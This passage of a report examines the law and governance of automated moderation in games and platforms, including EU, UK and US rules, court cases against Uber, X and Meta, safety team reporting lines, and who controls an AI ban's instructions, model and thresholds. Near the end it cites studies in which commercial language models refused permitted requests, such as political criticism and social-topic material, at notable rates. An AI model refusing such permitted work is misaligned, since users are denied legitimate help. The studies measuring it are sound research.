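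Most enforcement actions are probably too minor to have a significant effect under Article 22. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) describes a June 2024 ruling by the Ghent Court of Appeal in a Belgian politician's case against Meta. The court found that deleting posts and putting warnings on the politician's page had no significant effect. A shadowban that quietly reduced the page's reach did have one, because a politician depends on reaching voters. Meta could not rely on the contract exception because no person had taken part in the decision and the politician had no way to contest it.

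Meta also lost over the deletions. It had not properly told users that it made automated decisions, and the court held that this alone made the deletions unlawful. The politician won €27,279, according to Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*.

The same penalty can be trivial for one person and serious for another. A weekend's mute is a nuisance to most players, but a suspension could cost a professional player or a streamer their income. A permanent ban might have a legal effect even for an ordinary player, because it often ends the player's contract. When the ride-hailing company Uber shut out drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found a legal effect partly because Uber had ended its contract with them. That argument is untested for games, and a court might well consider losing a hobby less serious than losing a job.

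Enforcement based on a vendor's score may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A game company and its vendor could be in a similar position if a moderator almost always follows the vendor's toxicity score.

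### What counts as a human decision

The Uber case shows that a company can have human reviewers and still fail to prove that a person made the decision. Uber's software flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber permanently closed their accounts. Uber said a specialist team had investigated each flag and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" in 2021.

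In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court as saying that the review in these cases was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that the fourth driver had attended a personal interview before the deactivation, which made human involvement plausible.

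Uber lost because it could not show what its two reviewers had done. The court did not hold that two reviewers can never be enough. A log showing only two names and two clicks would have the same weakness. It would help to record what evidence each reviewer considered and why they agreed or disagreed with the software.

Uber had also refused to explain its fraud detection because it wanted to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming the system. The court ruled that refusing completely was disproportionate. In October 2023 a court held that Uber had still not complied and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions.

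The ruling on X, formerly Twitter, concerns a system that restricts accounts before a person reviews the decision. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, criticised an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material in a post on X. X's software hid his account from searches because of words in the post. X did not notify Mekić, who learned of the restriction from other users. Five days after the post, X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him.

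X argued in court that its decision to restrict a user's account was not automated because people had set the system's parameters. The Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, rejected this argument because the test is whether a person took part in the decision about that account. Human involvement requires someone to review the restriction, have the power to change it and consider all the relevant data. Carefully choosing a system's threshold therefore does not amount to making a human decision about any individual user.

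The restriction was serious enough for Article 22 to apply because Mekić used the account professionally. The court also considered what could have happened if X had reported him to the American clearing house for child abuse material. It accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated, but faulted X for telling him too little and too late. It ordered X to explain the factors behind the decision or pay €4,000 a day.

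A day later, a small-claims judge at the same court ruled on Mekić's rights under the DSA and his contract, finding that X had broken Article 17 and had failed to provide a usable point of contact (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). X said it could not be expected to explain itself at such a scale, but the judge replied that large platforms have greater obligations under the DSA. X also relied on a term that let it withdraw paid features "at any time and for any reason", which the judge held to be unfair to consumers. The judge awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for, which was his subscription fee for the days of the restriction.

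In the privacy case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2026 that X had to give Mekić access to his data. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, a reply to parliamentary questions, the Dutch state secretary van Bruggen (2026) wrote that companies could successfully refuse such access only in exceptional circumstances, but that the judgment applied existing law to one set of facts.

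### Does an appeal afterwards make up for it?

None of these cases settles whether a company may ban someone automatically and offer human review later. Article 22 seems to allow this if the contract exception applies, but that exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract. A company can argue that it could not run a large game without automated bans. However, regulators have read the exception narrowly, and a person could usually have checked a permanent ban before it took effect.

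In August 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and shut out others, temporarily or permanently, for low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped. It quotes the Dutch regulator's deputy chair saying that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

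A Dutch regulator fined Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions. The fine was about 1.9% of Uber's 2025 turnover, less than half the 4% maximum. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The regulator counted temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones, so calling a restriction provisional doesn't take it outside Article 22. Many safety teams want a system to freeze an account immediately and a person to investigate afterwards. That is easiest to defend when the freeze is short, the danger is serious and a person will review it soon. A player who loses chat for an hour has also lost much less than a driver who cannot earn. A separate EU directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a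 driver or other platform worker, but ordinary players have no equivalent protection. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

### Changes to the rules in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would have removed the main legal obstacle to banning first and reviewing later. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

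Member states seemed to agree, and by March 2026 a draft compromise no longer contained the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that the privacy amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a new text.

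Britain has moved in the direction the Commission wanted. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A company may now take significant automated decisions without showing that they are necessary for a contract. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and lets ministers specify what counts as such involvement.

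Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as information about a person's religion, health or sexuality. Moderation systems process a lot of this data in users' posts, so the looser rule may help an anti-cheat team more than a hate speech team.

### The people the law names

Most of these duties fall on the company as a whole, and it can decide which employee carries them out. But Article 41 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of operations and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. Its head must be a senior manager with no conflicting duties, who reports directly to the board and can warn it about risks. The company cannot remove this person without the board's approval.

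The compliance function advises staff, oversees the yearly independent audit and checks that the company has identified and reduced serious risks. It doesn't decide cases, and the law doesn't require it to choose thresholds. But it has a reason to be involved before a major change, because Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover moderation systems, so handing a large share of review to language models could well require one.

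The GDPR also requires companies of any size to carry out and record a data protection impact assessment before they use automated profiling for decisions with serious effects. In the assessment, the company must describe the system, test whether it is necessary and set out safeguards.

The British rules come closer to assigning responsibility within the company. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which users can encounter one another's content, including most games with chat, and it has no general exemption for small companies. Under Ofcom's code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, every provider should name a person who answers to its most senior governing body for illegal content, user reports and complaints. Services with more than seven million monthly UK users, and those with a significant risk of several kinds of illegal harm, should also give written responsibilities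 to the senior managers who make decisions about those risks. Services that meet both conditions should also have an internal function that checks whether their safety measures work.

A company may depart from the code if it meets the Act's duties another way and records how. The code covers illegal content, and a parallel code covers material harmful to children, so a manager may have written responsibility for grooming in voice chat while nobody has it for wrongful cheating bans. The Act itself requires a complaints procedure for users whose content or account the company restricts over illegal material. Users can also complain if they think the company used automated detection in a way its terms did not describe.

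### Why American users rarely win

In the United States, a company's own terms matter more than any moderation statute. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, online services are generally not liable as the publisher of what their users post, and they may restrict material they consider objectionable if they act in good faith. Courts have applied the first protection to decisions to remove content and close accounts, and the section's text does not distinguish between decisions made by people and those made by programs.

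Terms of service also matter. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeal court held that Section 230 barred a journalist's claim over a permanent ban. The court also noted that Twitter had reserved the right to suspend accounts at any time, for any or no reason. The Amsterdam judge later refused to apply a similar clause.

A company's promises to users can weaken its Section 230 defence. The federal appeal court for the western states ruled in *Calise v. Meta* (2024) that Section 230 does not block a claim that a company broke a contractual promise. Two months later, in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies*, it let users pursue a claim that an app had misled them by promising to unmask and ban bullies. A game company that advertises "human review of every ban" and then gives the job to an AI agent could face the same kind of claim. Companies may therefore find it legally safest to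 promise nothing, which is worse for players.

Future lawsuits over automated bans are likely to rely on such promises, on consumer protection law, and on purchases that a player loses with the account. Players might also sue over the ban notice, because Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, and the company, or its AI, writes the notice itself. If a notice sent to other people falsely stated that a player had groomed a child, the company would have trouble blaming a user for the statement.

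Many terms of service send disputes to private arbitration, which keeps most small claims out of court. Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, and the company must pay a fee for each. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, dropped compulsory arbitration in 2024 after lawyers organised mass claims over game prices. A single faulty wave of bans could also give many players nearly identical claims.

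The Constitution also protects platforms that choose what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws restricting moderation, the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for a feed as expression. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the result, wondered whether the same protection would apply if a platform's owners let an AI decide for itself what is hateful. Because no majority has answered that question, companies have a reason to keep evidence that people wrote the rules their agents apply.

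California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The definition requires a person who can interpret the system's output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. That is close to what the Amsterdam court demanded of X. But the rules apply only to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare, so they don't cover an ordinary ban, though they might cover a decision that cuts off a paid creator's work.

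### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The AI Act mostly does not cover automated enforcement. It places its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and its list of those uses does not include moderating content or punishing players.

Moderation of voice chat could be an exception, because the high-risk list includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. The Act distinguishes between detecting an obvious feature, such as a raised voice, and inferring an emotion. Voice moderation software that only detects shouting is therefore probably outside the high-risk category, but software that infers that the speaker is angry may be in it.

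According to Digital Policy Alert, EU amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes how the AI half of the Omnibus, which contained these amendments, moved ahead of the privacy half, with a provisional deal on 7 May. A company that lets an AI agent discuss a ban with a player must already make clear that the player is talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

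### What the law prescribes and what it leaves open

| Decision | Person, role or record the law prescribes | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | EU: terms that describe automated tools and human review | Most of the rules, and who writes them |
| Setting a threshold | EU: published indicators of accuracy, except from small companies | The number, and who chooses it |
| Removing a post or muting a player | EU: a statement of reasons that discloses automation | Whether a person looks first |
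| Imposing a penalty with serious effects | EU: a person who can change the decision, unless an exception applies; UK: a person on request | Which person, and how long they spend |
| Deciding a complaint | EU platforms above the size limit: qualified staff | Staffing, and how much AI may draft |
| Introducing a new system | EU: an impact assessment if it profiles people for serious decisions; the largest platforms also assess wider risks | Who approves the launch |
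| Answering to regulators | Largest EU platforms: an independent head of compliance; UK code: a named accountable person | Which team owns each enforcement decision |
| Banning a US player | No general requirement | Almost everything, within its own promises |

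## Where should the safety function sit, and to whom should it report?

The largest EU platforms must have an independent compliance function, but the law otherwise lets companies place their trust and safety staff almost anywhere. The choice matters more once an AI system acts on its own, because someone who doubts one of its thresholds has to persuade whichever team controls it, while a moderator can just decide a doubtful case differently.

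### One team or several

TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, a guide from the field's professional association, describes two basic arrangements. In a centralised model, a single team writes the rules, enforces them and advises product teams as they design features. In a dispersed model, safety staff work inside each business unit and report to its head, and the company has no central team.

A central safety team can apply the same rules to every product, and its head answers for all of them. The team may also be represented in executive meetings. But colleagues may come to see it as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to discussions of new features. Safety staff spread across product teams are already in those discussions, but their boss may have growth targets that their advice would make harder to meet.

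Dispersed teams also come to apply different standards. Suppose a publisher runs a shooter and a football game, and players use the same account for both. The shooter's team lets its AI ban players when the estimated probability of a violation reaches 80%, while the football game's team requires 95%. Different standards may suit different audiences, but if a ban covers the shared account, the shooter team's mistakes also lock people out of the football game, whose own team would not have banned them.

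According to TSPA, most large technology companies have centralised their trust and safety teams, though some with several very large services use hybrids. In one possible hybrid, safety staff sit with each product team but all report to a single head of trust and safety.

| Model | Consistency | Influence on product design | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | High | Depends on whether product teams ask for advice | Stronger, because safety has its own head |
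| Dispersed | Low | Strong from day to day | Weak, because the head of the business unit is the boss |
| Hybrid | Fairly high | Strong if product teams accept the embedded staff | In between, because staff answer to one team and work beside another |

Centralising safety staff doesn't guarantee that they talk to one another. TSPA describes central teams that divide by function, by service or by type of abuse. When teams divide by function, policy writers and reviewers belong to separate groups. A researcher quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) called the result "the gap between policy and protocol". Policy writers state what they intend, and somebody else turns it into steps for reviewers. A language model that reads the policy directly removes some of those steps, but only if the policy writers see how the model applies their text.

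### Chief executive, operations or legal

The head of a central team usually reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the general counsel. *Advice for Building a World Class Trust and Safety Function*, by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, gives a slightly different list of where the function commonly sits: legal, operations and product.

Reporting to the chief executive signals that safety is a priority, but it also exposes the team to the chief executive's own enthusiasms. Del Harvey, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, told Blackwell that Dick Costolo, then chief executive, once heard from friends that users didn't need the block button. Twitter replaced blocking with muting for about six hours. When Harvey and a researcher at Meta sketched how moderation really works, they included a channel for "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite".

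When safety reports to a chief operating officer, its leader is used to running large workforces and vendors, which was most of the job when people decided the cases. TSPA warns that safety may lose out under this arrangement when it conflicts with revenue. TikTok has used this structure. *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team* (Ascott, 2025) reports that operations head Adam Presser oversaw the trust and safety unit and sent its staff the memo announcing layoffs.

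A safety team that reports to the general counsel can benefit from lawyers' influence over colleagues, but it may concentrate on compliance and have little say in new products. The boss's other responsibilities also matter a great deal. Data & Society's *Origins of Trust and Safety* notes that Alexander Macgillivray, once Twitter's general counsel, was also in charge of trust and safety, public policy and communications. Under that arrangement, the same person handles complaints from governments and oversees the team that decides whether to remove the content they object to. Political pressure can affect these decisions under any reporting line. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, recalled that foreign governments asked for the removal of "fake accounts" that really belonged to critics, and that company leaders sometimes told staff to comply to appease the government.

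All this is based on professional experience, and TSPA gives no data on whether users fare better under one reporting line than another. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because companies that already care about safety are probably more likely to have their head of safety report to the chief executive.

### How much influence safety teams have

Blackwell held six workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who work on or study content moderation. Participants described companies that put growth first. Disabato said that at Facebook "anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement", which the whole company was trying to increase. Performance reviews there rewarded new features over maintenance, so people avoided the slow work of making moderation run well. Watching an AI system for errors after launch is also maintenance work.

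A data scientist in the workshops gave another reason for neglect. Executives find it easier to justify doing nothing because users see moderation mistakes at once, while a community with too little moderation deteriorates slowly and the damage is hard to measure. The same delay could make it easy to cut the staff who check an automated system, since the savings appear in the next quarter, before the errors build up.

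*I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) draws on interviews with 47 current and former trust and safety professionals, mostly in middle or senior roles, between June 2023 and July 2024. Many said colleagues saw them as a cost centre or as people who block new products. They felt responsible for serious harm but had limited freedom to act on it, and they expected automation, vendors and regulation to reduce that freedom further.

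In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) report much the same from interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies. The interviewees had no authority over products and depended on personal relationships and the support of senior leaders. Product teams responded to arguments that a change would help the company comply with regulation or improve product quality, but concerns that fitted neither argument usually led to no change. A wrongful mute in an American game is one such concern, because it breaks no law and costs the company almost nothing.

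Layoffs weaken this kind of influence by breaking up personal relationships, as the Meta employee looking for disbanded teams discovered, and by making it riskier to object. Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* says that in 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump "I have a staff problem", meaning employees who wanted Facebook to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later, many of those employees had lost their jobs. By 2025, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other platforms had gone through rolling layoffs, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025).

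These studies have weaknesses. People in most professions would tell an interviewer that they deserve more money and respect. Blackwell, who works in the field, recruited industry participants largely through existing contacts. All but two of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees still worked in technology, so the study may understate the effects of layoffs. Still, three separate groups gave similar accounts, and some of the bluntest criticism of product incentives came from a former product manager.

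### The three lines

Banks and other companies have a standard way to separate people who take risks from people who check them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains the Institute of Internal Auditors' version. The first two lines belong to management. The first provides the product and manages its risks. The second offers expertise and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the other two are doing their jobs.

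The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies had adopted it, although they had internal auditors.

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the three lines of defense for an AI service to the department that develops and operates it, the risk management department and internal audit, respectively. For an AI agent that mutes and bans players, the first line would be the engineers, product managers and operations staff who build and run it. The second line would set limits that the first could not change on its own, such as the heaviest penalty the agent may impose or the highest acceptable rate of wrongful bans, and would check whether the agent stayed within them. Internal audit would then check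 whether anyone had acted the last time the agent exceeded a limit.

Safety teams are used to checking product teams' work. When a product team builds a new voice chat feature and the safety team reviews it, the safety team is in the second line. But if the safety team also runs the AI that mutes people in that chat, it is in the first line for that AI. It may have written the rules, tuned the threshold, chosen the sample and trained the people who label it. If it then reports that 94% of mutes were correct, nobody outside the team has tested that figure. An honest team can still miss problems, especially if its main target is to reduce abuse and it spends its time looking for missed violations.

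A company could separate running the AI from checking it by giving the AI to engineering and leaving the safety team to judge it, but then the people running the system would know less about abuse. Splitting the safety team into an operating group and a checking group costs little, but both groups would report to the same boss, who is responsible for the system and would be the first to hear bad news about it. A large platform should probably let the safety team run the AI and have a separate risk or compliance team set its limits and measure its performance. One common criticism of the three lines model is that the second line lacks the expertise to challenge the first. A risk officer hired from a bank, for example, may not know which insults are jokes between friends, so the checking team should include some former moderators.

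Schuett lists other criticisms. The second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, so second-line staff need direct access to the agent's logs. Extra layers cost money, and they can give a false sense of security because each team assumes another has looked.

Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey was small and measured only perceptions. The case for the model therefore rests mainly on the idea that people shouldn't assess their own work.

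### Meta moves risk reviews to product teams

In 2025 Meta gave its first line more responsibility for checking risks. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR investigation based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's reviews of privacy and social risks. These reviews happen before launch and cover changes such as algorithm updates, new safety features and changes to how people share content. They are separate from the review of individual posts.

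Meta previously required risk assessors, nearly all of them human, to approve an update before it could reach the company's billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

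Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things, including how fast they launch products. Krieger said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An anonymous former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds that assessing a new product takes expertise from several disciplines.

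Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing them, and that it still used human expertise for new and complex issues. It also pointed to the $8 billion it had invested in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could cut duplicated effort if people kept a check on it.

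The documents show that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's reply, since a change to a teenager's settings page can be trivial. But the assurance depends on projects being sorted correctly into low and high risk, and the sorting starts with answers from the team that wants to launch.

Audits may miss risky changes that should have gone to human reviewers. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 50 carry serious risks. It sends 100 changes to human reviewers, including 40 of the risky ones. The AI approves the other 900, including the remaining 10 risky ones. If auditors pick 50 of those 900 at random, they have about a 56% chance of finding none of the 10. Auditors would do better to focus on changes that affect children, private messages or enforcement. NPR's report gives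 no results from Meta's audits, so it is hard to tell whether the new process lets more harm through.

In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk and privacy teams. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for product, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Radical Compliance, in *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, doubts that AI was the main reason. Meta had hired quickly in the early 2020s, and its memo described replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a consistent automated process, which a maturing company might do without any AI.

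Some outside checks remain. Under its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, Meta must have independent audits of its privacy controls every other year until 2039. The settlement doesn't cover whether Meta suspends the right accounts. Decisions about products and user data in the EU stayed with Meta's Irish headquarters.

### Product, safety or legal control

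Product teams can prevent abuse that other teams mostly punish afterward. They can turn off voice chat with strangers by default, or ask users whether they really want to send an insult. Matthew Katsaros, a Yale researcher who had worked at Twitter and Facebook, told Blackwell that "most moderation is happening far too late". Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*, argue from interviews with 19 people in the field that safety work has to be part of product design. The main objection, from Krieger, is that product managers answer for launches and growth. A company can change what it rewards, but this is difficult in practice. A bonus for fewer abuse reports, for instance, might tempt a team to hide the report button, and a senior designer at a game company told Blackwell that "basically no one" feels they have good measures of success.

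Safety staff know the most about abuse, and protecting users was by far the most common motive among the professionals Shulruff and Menking interviewed. But they cite an earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews, which concluded that such staff mainly protect their companies. Good intentions are in any case a weak basis for authority. 5Rights Foundation's *Advancing Trust & Safety* (2025) argues for professional standards that would give safety teams the power to act and make clear that executives are responsible for their decisions.

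Under safety-led control, the safety team may set its AI to punish too readily, because it gets blamed for missing a predator but seldom for banning an innocent player. Measuring wrongful enforcement actions separately would counter this, as long as the results count as much in the team's evaluation as the abuse it stops.

Placing the safety function under the legal department gives it authority. Ahlawat and colleagues found that arguments about regulation persuaded product teams when little else did, and a general counsel can make those arguments with the most force. But Citron and Waldman (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that the field is turning into a compliance exercise and that paperwork has replaced collaboration on safety. A compliance team works to satisfy the law, which may require different measures from making a service safer.

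Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, is not convinced that compliance is to blame for the field's decline. Jackson thinks companies relaxed their hate speech rules or released harmful chatbots apparently because they didn't care about the consequences, and adds that many of the field's achievements came from public pressure and the threat of regulation. This is a fair defence of regulation, but it doesn't show that lawyers should run enforcement. In the United States, the law gives most banned players no remedy, so a legal team has little professional reason to worry about them.

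Safety-led control looks like the best of the three options for running an AI enforcement system, if another team measures the system's mistakes. Safety staff have the knowledge the job needs, and separate measurement deals with their main bias. Product teams would first have to care less about growth, a much larger change to ask of a company.

### A studio with forty people

A small game studio can't have three lines, and the choice between a centralised and a dispersed team hardly matters when the team is one person. In young companies people "wear many hats", as Shulruff and Menking put it, and roles become specialised as the company grows. Some start-ups barely moderate at all. Eric Gilbert, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Blackwell that he had seen at least two where the first real moderation happened because a user knew somebody at the company.

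At a studio of forty people that buys a voice moderation system from a vendor, the community manager might write the rules, adjust the system's settings, hear the appeals and report to the founder. This manager has some advantages over a department head at a large platform. If one type of lobby produces most of the abuse, the manager can ask the designer to change it the same afternoon. The founder will also hear about a bad ban quickly, though mostly from players who know how to reach the founder.

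The weakness is that the same person sets up the system and judges complaints about it. The studio can fix most of this with little extra work by having someone else, such as the head of customer support, hear the appeals and check 50 automated actions a week. At three minutes each, the checks would take two and a half hours. The vendor's accuracy reports can't replace these checks, because the vendor helps to run the system and wants to keep the contract. At least two people should also know how to switch the system off, in case a faulty update arrives while the community manager is on holiday.

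## Which team should own which decision?

A company can put its safety team in charge of an AI system without making clear who decides what the system does. A single automated ban depends on at least eleven decisions. People in several departments make them, and some of those people don't realise that their decisions affect players.

### Eleven decisions behind one ban

Suppose an AI agent polices voice chat in an online shooter. It hears a player say "I'm going to find you and kill you" and suspends the account for seven days. Before and after that moment, people at the company have to decide:

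1. How to word the rule. A policy writer has prohibited threats of violence.
2. How to translate the rule into instructions for the model. Players in a shooter talk about killing each other all evening, so someone has told the model to ignore threats about the match and act on threats about real life.
3. Which model to use. A different one might have assumed that "find you" meant on the map.
4. Where to set the threshold.
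5. Which penalties the agent may impose without a person's approval.
6. When to launch the agent, and in which countries and game modes.
7. Whether to approve later changes to any of these.
8. When to stop the agent in an emergency.
9. Whether to override it in a single case, for example because a moderator can hear that the two players are friends.
10. Whether to reinstate accounts, one at a time after appeals or thousands at once after a fault, and what to give back.
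11. Whether to report the threat to the police, or a failure of the system to a regulator.

Most companies know which team writes the rules and which team talks to the police. They are more likely to put the wrong team in charge of the model's instructions and the choice of model, because both look like engineering work.

### How an edit to the instructions changes the rule

An engineer who edits an agent's instructions can change the rule it enforces as easily as a policy writer can. Suppose the instructions tell the agent to mute players who "use slurs against another player", and an engineer cuts the last three words to save money. The agent now mutes friends who use a reclaimed slur among themselves, even though the published rule hasn't changed and no policy writer has seen the edit.

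Rewording a policy can change a model's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify tested this in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), using 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. They gave a small OpenAI model the same policy in several styles and asked it to sort the requests into categories such as hate and self-harm. Bullet points and sections produced the most accurate results, and wordy descriptions the least accurate. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but they led to different verdicts on some requests.

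Newer models may be less sensitive to punctuation, but the last result matters for any company that tests its instructions. Suppose two versions each get 2,100 clips wrong out of 10,000, and 1,600 of those clips are the same. Each version then gets 500 clips wrong that the other gets right, so 1,000 clips get a different yes-or-no verdict, which a team that compared only accuracy scores would miss.

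In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that language models also take discretion away from the people who draft policy. They draw on legal theory's distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule because the drafter has decided in advance what speed is too fast, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because it leaves that decision to the police officer or judge. Facebook spent years making its hate speech policy more like a set of rules. The policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 at the end of 2024, and still had about 1,300 after Meta loosened it in 2025.

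When a language model applies those 1,300 words, it combines them with a huge number of patterns from its training, which Keydar and colleagues call "rules by the millions". Nobody at the platform wrote these patterns, and nobody can list them.

Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a one-line definition of hate speech and the claim that Jews own nearly every major American television channel. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech. It changed its answer when the sentence began "According to NYT", but not when the sentence credited Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. The definition did not mention sources. A policy team might well want an exception for news reporting, but here the model introduced the exception, and the team would not have known about it without running the test.

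Three sentences and one model are only an illustration. Keydar and colleagues also maintain that the model's verdicts change with relevant context and stay stable otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with the punctuation results from Spotify. Either way, a policy team now has to look at verdicts to learn what rule it is enforcing, because it can no longer learn this by rereading its own text.

The model also receives instructions from its developer. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the developer's instructions should take priority if they conflict with those of the company using the model. Many developers keep their instructions confidential.

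*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a separate review of 287 papers, found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. Some researchers reported that explicit instructions made unsafe output less frequent. Others found that models followed them unreliably, or that the people who wrote them could not predict their effect. The review warns policymakers of a "false sense of control", which applies equally to a manager who approves new instructions by reading them.

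### Choosing a model is also a policy decision

Two models with identical instructions can enforce different rules. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compared how models handled material on social topics that needed little or no moderation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Models also differed in which topics they refused most often, and refusals on a single topic changed over time without public explanation.

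*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026) tested whether ten commercial models would write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% about countries that permit it. Some models justified a refusal with a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised other named leaders.

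Both projects measured what models were willing to write or answer. A model that won't write a poem against a king might still allow one that a user posts, and neither project tested insults in a game lobby. But the differences between models are large enough that a company should compare them on its own cases before replacing one with another.

Companies may face this choice even if they never plan to switch tools, because a vendor can retire the one they use. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) notes the retirement of Perspective API, which prominent platforms used to score abusive language. Every customer that relied on it has to find a substitute, and each substitute will treat slightly different content as abusive.

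### What a responsibility chart can and can't do

Many companies assign roles in each decision with a responsibility chart, often called a RACI chart after its four roles. Responsible people do the work, and one accountable person answers for the result. Consulted people give their views before the decision, and informed people are told afterwards. When an engineer installs new instructions for the agent, the engineer is responsible, and the policy lead who must explain the effects of those instructions is accountable.

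These charts have well-known weaknesses. The words "responsible" and "accountable" are so close in meaning that staff mix them up. The list of consulted people tends to grow because every team wants to be on it. If four teams are consulted in turn and each takes three days to respond, an edit that took an afternoon to write waits twelve days. A chart can also name an accountable person who has no access to the agent's settings, so someone else controls the outcome. The charts also don't show what happens when the people consulted object.

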